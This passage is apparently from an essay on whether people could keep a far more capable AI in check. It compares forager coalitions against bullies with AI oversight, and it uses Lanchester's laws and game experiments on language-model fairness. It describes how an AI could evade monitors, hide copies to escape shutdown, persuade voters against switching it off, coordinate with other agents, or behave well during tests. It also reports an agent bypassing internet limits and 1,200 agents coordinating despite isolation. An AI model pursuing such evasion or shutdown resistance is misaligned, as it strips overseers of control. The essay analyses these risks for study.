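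Some developers and governments have tried to set limits. *AI Authoritarianism* (Whitehead and Whitehead) reports that the AI company Anthropic clashed with the Pentagon in 2026 because it insisted on keeping restrictions on two uses of its technology, one of them mass domestic surveillance. A company's refusal can work like an officer's, but only if the government can't get an equally capable system from another company.

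The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI, including many uses in policing and the courts, once those rules take effect. However, the Act exempts systems that governments use only for military, defence or national security purposes, the areas where a ruler's dependence on human obedience matters most.

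## Whether people could level a far more capable AI

A ruler with a robot army is still one mortal person, and the robots could in principle obey someone else. If an AI system pursued its own goals and could plan, research and persuade far better than any person, people would be more like a forager camp facing a very strong bully. By 2026, AI systems outperformed experts at some of these tasks but still needed human help with others.

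Freestone's *The perennial alignment problem* (2026) connects the control of human rulers with the control of AI. It begins with early humans throwing stones and, in Wrangham's account, weaker men murdering sleeping tyrants, then turns to the rowers whose importance to the Athenian navy gave ordinary men political power. Freestone describes leaders who neither need nor fear their people as tyrants. Rulers, human or machine, sometimes have good values, but people need a way to control those that don't. Freestone thinks the old means are failing because "throwing stones won't cut it and we no longer row the triremes."

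The essay is a series of short observations, so it doesn't test this conclusion. One test is whether the conditions that helped foragers would also hold against an AI system. Foragers could see a bully overreach, talk without him and hurt him together. They also outnumbered him, he needed them, and they could leave.

### Seeing the danger and conferring in private

People in a camp of thirty see most of what a bully does. Developers can also see much of what their AI systems do, because they record the systems' actions and often their written reasoning, but there can be too much to read. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) coordinated even though OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that investigators had to rely on AI, which was often unreliable, to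 read much of the logs. If 1,200 agents ran day and night, watching each one continuously would take 3,600 people working eight-hour shifts.

People did find out in that case, but one of the investigators wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that it was a major warning shot and might be the last. A more capable system might learn what its watchers look for and avoid it, and it would also leave them less time to act. A system that worked a hundred times as fast as a person could do a year's planning in under four days, while a bully in a camp usually rises slowly enough for people to gossip about him.

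People can easily confer today without an AI system listening, since it learns only what people type or what its operators let it see. But while a camp can agree on a plan around one fire, shutting down a widely used system could require engineers, officials and governments in many countries to agree, mostly over networks that a capable system might be able to read. Spying on so many people used to require a huge staff. By Freestone's figure, one East German in 63 informed for the Stasi, the secret police, which eventually became too expensive, whereas AI can monitor people for much less money. People could still meet without their phones, but only slowly and in small groups.

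### Hurting the system and being needed by it

People own the chips and supply the electricity that every AI system runs on, and governments can withdraw a system's legal permission to operate. Developers have used some of this control. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In September it said it would pause training and testing of its most capable models after an agent bypassed limits on its internet access. Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

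These pauses show that a company can stop systems that it alone runs. Since the companies chose when to stop, the pauses are weak evidence about whether outsiders could stop a system against its developer's wishes, or whether anyone could stop one that resisted.

A bully also has only one body, whereas software can run in many places. If people had an independent 90% chance of shutting down each copy of a system, they would have only a 12% chance of shutting down all of twenty copies (0.9²⁰). The strongest models need many specialised chips, which makes a stolen copy hard to hide, but nobody can recall a model that its developer has published for download.

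The threat of shutdown could restrain a system if being shut down would keep it from achieving its goals. But the same threat would give it a reason to hide copies of itself or to strike first, as Hobbes expected people who fear one another to do.

Waldner (2025), in *Open Opportunities in AI Safety, Alignment, and Ethics (AI SAE)*, expects people to have leverage at first, because a system that exists only on servers needs people to act for it in the physical world, and working through existing institutions is easier than doing without them. Waldner adds that this cooperation may not last and could turn into exploitation as easily as partnership. Robots that could build and repair data centres would remove much of the system's need for people, just as automated forces would remove a government's need for soldiers.

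### What numbers are worth

Under Lanchester's laws, the world's population of about eight billion seems to give people an advantage, but each extra copy of an AI system reduces it. The table shows how many times as effective as a person each copy would have to be to match 1,000 people.

| Copies facing 1,000 people | Effectiveness each copy needs, one at a time (*n* rule) | Effectiveness each copy needs, all at once (*n*² rule) |
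|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

Under the *n*² rule, doubling the number of copies strengthens the system as much as making each copy four times as effective. People take about twenty years to raise another adult, but running another copy of the system requires only enough free chips.

The table is only an illustration, because nobody knows what it would mean for an AI system to be 100 times as effective as a person. In Lanchester's equations, effectiveness is the rate at which a fighter puts opponents out of action. For an AI system, the ratio depends on the task, since a system might write software 1,000 times as fast as a programmer and be unable to change a fuse. The tasks that matter depend on how the conflict develops, and one unnoticed security flaw could matter more than any average across tasks. A system that scores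 twice as high as a person on a test is not necessarily twice as good at winning a conflict.

Freestone's example of Atahualpa, the Inka ruler, shows that a head count can mislead, because larger numbers help only if people can use them in time. At Cajamarca in 1532, Francisco Pizarro and 168 men took him prisoner and, by Freestone's figures, killed seven thousand of his subjects without losing anyone. Pizarro attacked by surprise, with horses and steel weapons, and most of Atahualpa's attendants were unarmed. Taken literally, the *n*² rule would instead make each Spaniard at least 1,700 times as effective as each of the dead.

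It is easy to leave one company's AI for another's, but giving up AI altogether is harder for a firm or a country because its rivals would keep using it. The disadvantage of going without it grows as the systems improve. Foragers could escape a bully by leaving him, whereas people who stopped using AI would still live under governments and beside companies that relied on it. Having several independent developers gives users some power over each of them, but it would not protect people from systems that acted together.

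### Setting AI systems against one another

People could use weaker AI systems to help level a stronger one by watching it, since those systems can read its logs far faster than people can. In a conflict, three weaker systems could, under the *n*² rule, match one nine times as effective as each of them.

The checkers would have to differ from one another. If each of five independent checkers missed a given act of sabotage 30% of the time, all five would miss it only 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). Five copies of the same model might share a blind spot, and then all five would miss the sabotage 30% of the time.

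Experiments give mixed results on whether language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, would make good enforcers. *Outraged AI* (2025) found that the models punished unfair divisions of money more often than people did, even a split of 16 to 14, and that the price of punishing affected them less. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players could contribute tokens to a group and, in some games, punish one another. Punishment raised people's final contributions by about 12 tokens but lowered the models' by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. The models often punished the wrong players, including conspicuous contributors.

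In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), groups of five AI agents elected a manager who could punish and reward them. Groups whose agents all ran on the same model never replaced a manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in only 4 of 48. Challengers split the opposing vote. Foragers can avoid this by talking beforehand, but these agents could send messages too. Some managers served their groups well, so the result doesn't prove that the agents tolerated bad ones. Each version of the game had at most five runs, and some of the models, such as GPT-4o, were fairly old.

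AI systems could also form a coalition, as the 1,200 agents did. Copies of one model may have similar goals and can share information much faster than people can. Even a balance of power among AI systems would not necessarily protect people. Systems able to harm one another might agree on fair terms among themselves and leave people out, as the colonists in Hume's example left out Native Americans. People would be safer if some of the systems needed them or reliably cared about them.

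### Persuasion and dependence

An AI system could also weaken a human coalition by talking to its members. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. On a 100-point scale of agreement with a policy, AI moved people by about 13 points, while elite debaters moved them by about 8. AI also raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional canvassers did.

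The advantage came largely from speed. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, debaters who had practised against it did as well as it did. The number of factual claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and people could hardly tell which claims were false.

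Suppose 60 of 100 voters want to switch off an AI system, and 25 of them talk to it first. In the experiments, 48% of people who initially opposed a position supported it after talking to the AI. At that rate, 12 of the 25 would change sides, leaving 48 voters who want to switch it off, a minority. A real dispute could go differently, because the participants were discussing British policies in a paid study, and people might be more suspicious of a system arguing for its own survival.

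The AI's influence also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months. That would help a coalition that could wait and vote again, but not one that had to act within a week.

An AI may not need to persuade anybody to keep it running if switching it off would do too much harm. A camp that expels a bully loses one hunter, but a country that switches off the AI running its payments, hospitals and power grid could hurt millions of its own people. Each company or country would also want its rivals to stop first, much as each forager would want somebody else to confront the bully. Keeping trained staff and older systems in reserve would make a shutdown easier, but owners would have to pay for them even in years when nothing went wrong.

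### Fairness that comes from training

Levelling would matter less if AI systems treated people fairly without any pressure to do so. Humans may have come to value fairness because they lived among people who could hurt or leave them, but developers can train a system to act fairly even if it has never faced an equal.

Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, gave eight language models the dictator's role in the dictator game. Most of the models typically split the money equally, whereas people on average keep more than two thirds. When the models split it unequally, they usually gave away more than half, though one, Qwen, was more often selfish.

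The same behaviour in people would be evidence that they value fairness for its own sake, because the recipients couldn't refuse. But a language model has no use for ten dollars, so its answer may only reflect descriptions of decent behaviour in its training texts. The wording of the instructions also affected the results. One Gemini model was far more generous when the researchers wrote "BTC" than when they wrote "Bitcoin".

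Models can behave much like people in the ultimatum game too. Affonso (2026) found in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* that Anthropic's models offered 40% to 50% of the total, while people offer 40% on average. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that models also reject low offers unless they are instructed to act as pure payoff maximisers, so an operator can sometimes remove this fairness with a one-sentence instruction.

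Affonso also used games in which players who are fair only for strategic reasons should act differently from those who value fairness itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if both cooperate, but each does better still by cheating the other. When the game lasts ten rounds, a player who cheats in the last one can't be punished for it. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, well above the 10% to 20% that is usual for people. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Most of these top models played each opponent only once per game, so the percentages are rough, but cooperation in the first nine rounds clearly didn't guarantee cooperation in the tenth.

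Giving one player more power is a closer test. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four copies of a model took money from a shared pool of $120. Whatever they left doubled each round, up to $120, so together they could take half the pool every round without depleting it. In one version, all four were equals. In another, a "boss" moved last, after seeing what the others had taken. In a third, a "king" moved last and could take everything that remained. The table gives the average number of rounds the pool lasted, out of 12.

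| Model | Four equals | With a boss | With a king |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| GPT-5 | 12 | 12 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 | 4.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12 | 7.8 | 2.0 |
| o3 | 12 | 8.4 | 7.2 |
| o4-mini | 8.8 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

Each version used the same models, so the difference came from the change in power. That fits the view that fairness depends on parity, at least for these models. The kings were greedy, but they also hurt themselves. GPT-4o mini's king took about 96% of what the others had left, and the whole group earned only $42, compared with $1,032 when the models were equals. A king that planned better would have kept the pool from running out and might still have taken most of the benefit. In runs where the pool lasted, the GPT-4o and o3 kings took little until the final round and then took a large share.

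*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports a similar change in a game where the players' combined choices set a price. Agents cooperated when they valued the outcome about equally, but switched abruptly to selfish play when their valuations differed widely. These are small games with imaginary money, and GPT-4o cooperated under a king, so unequal power does not always lead to collapse. Still, the results are a reason not to infer how a system would use great power from how it behaves among equals.

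Trained fairness can also change with each new version of a model. Among the small OpenAI models Affonso tested, cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive releases. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) likewise found that the choice of model affected behaviour more than the rules of the game did. Developers could test each version and reject the unfair ones, but they would have to value fairness enough to give up a more profitable system.

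In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), 2,658 participants judged selfish splits in the dictator game less acceptable from an AI than from a person. Such disapproval can influence companies that need customers and governments that need votes. It would not influence an AI that needed neither and trained its own successors, unless that AI already cared what people thought. Developers can test whether it cares only while they can still switch it off, and a capable AI might behave well during the test to avoid being switched off.
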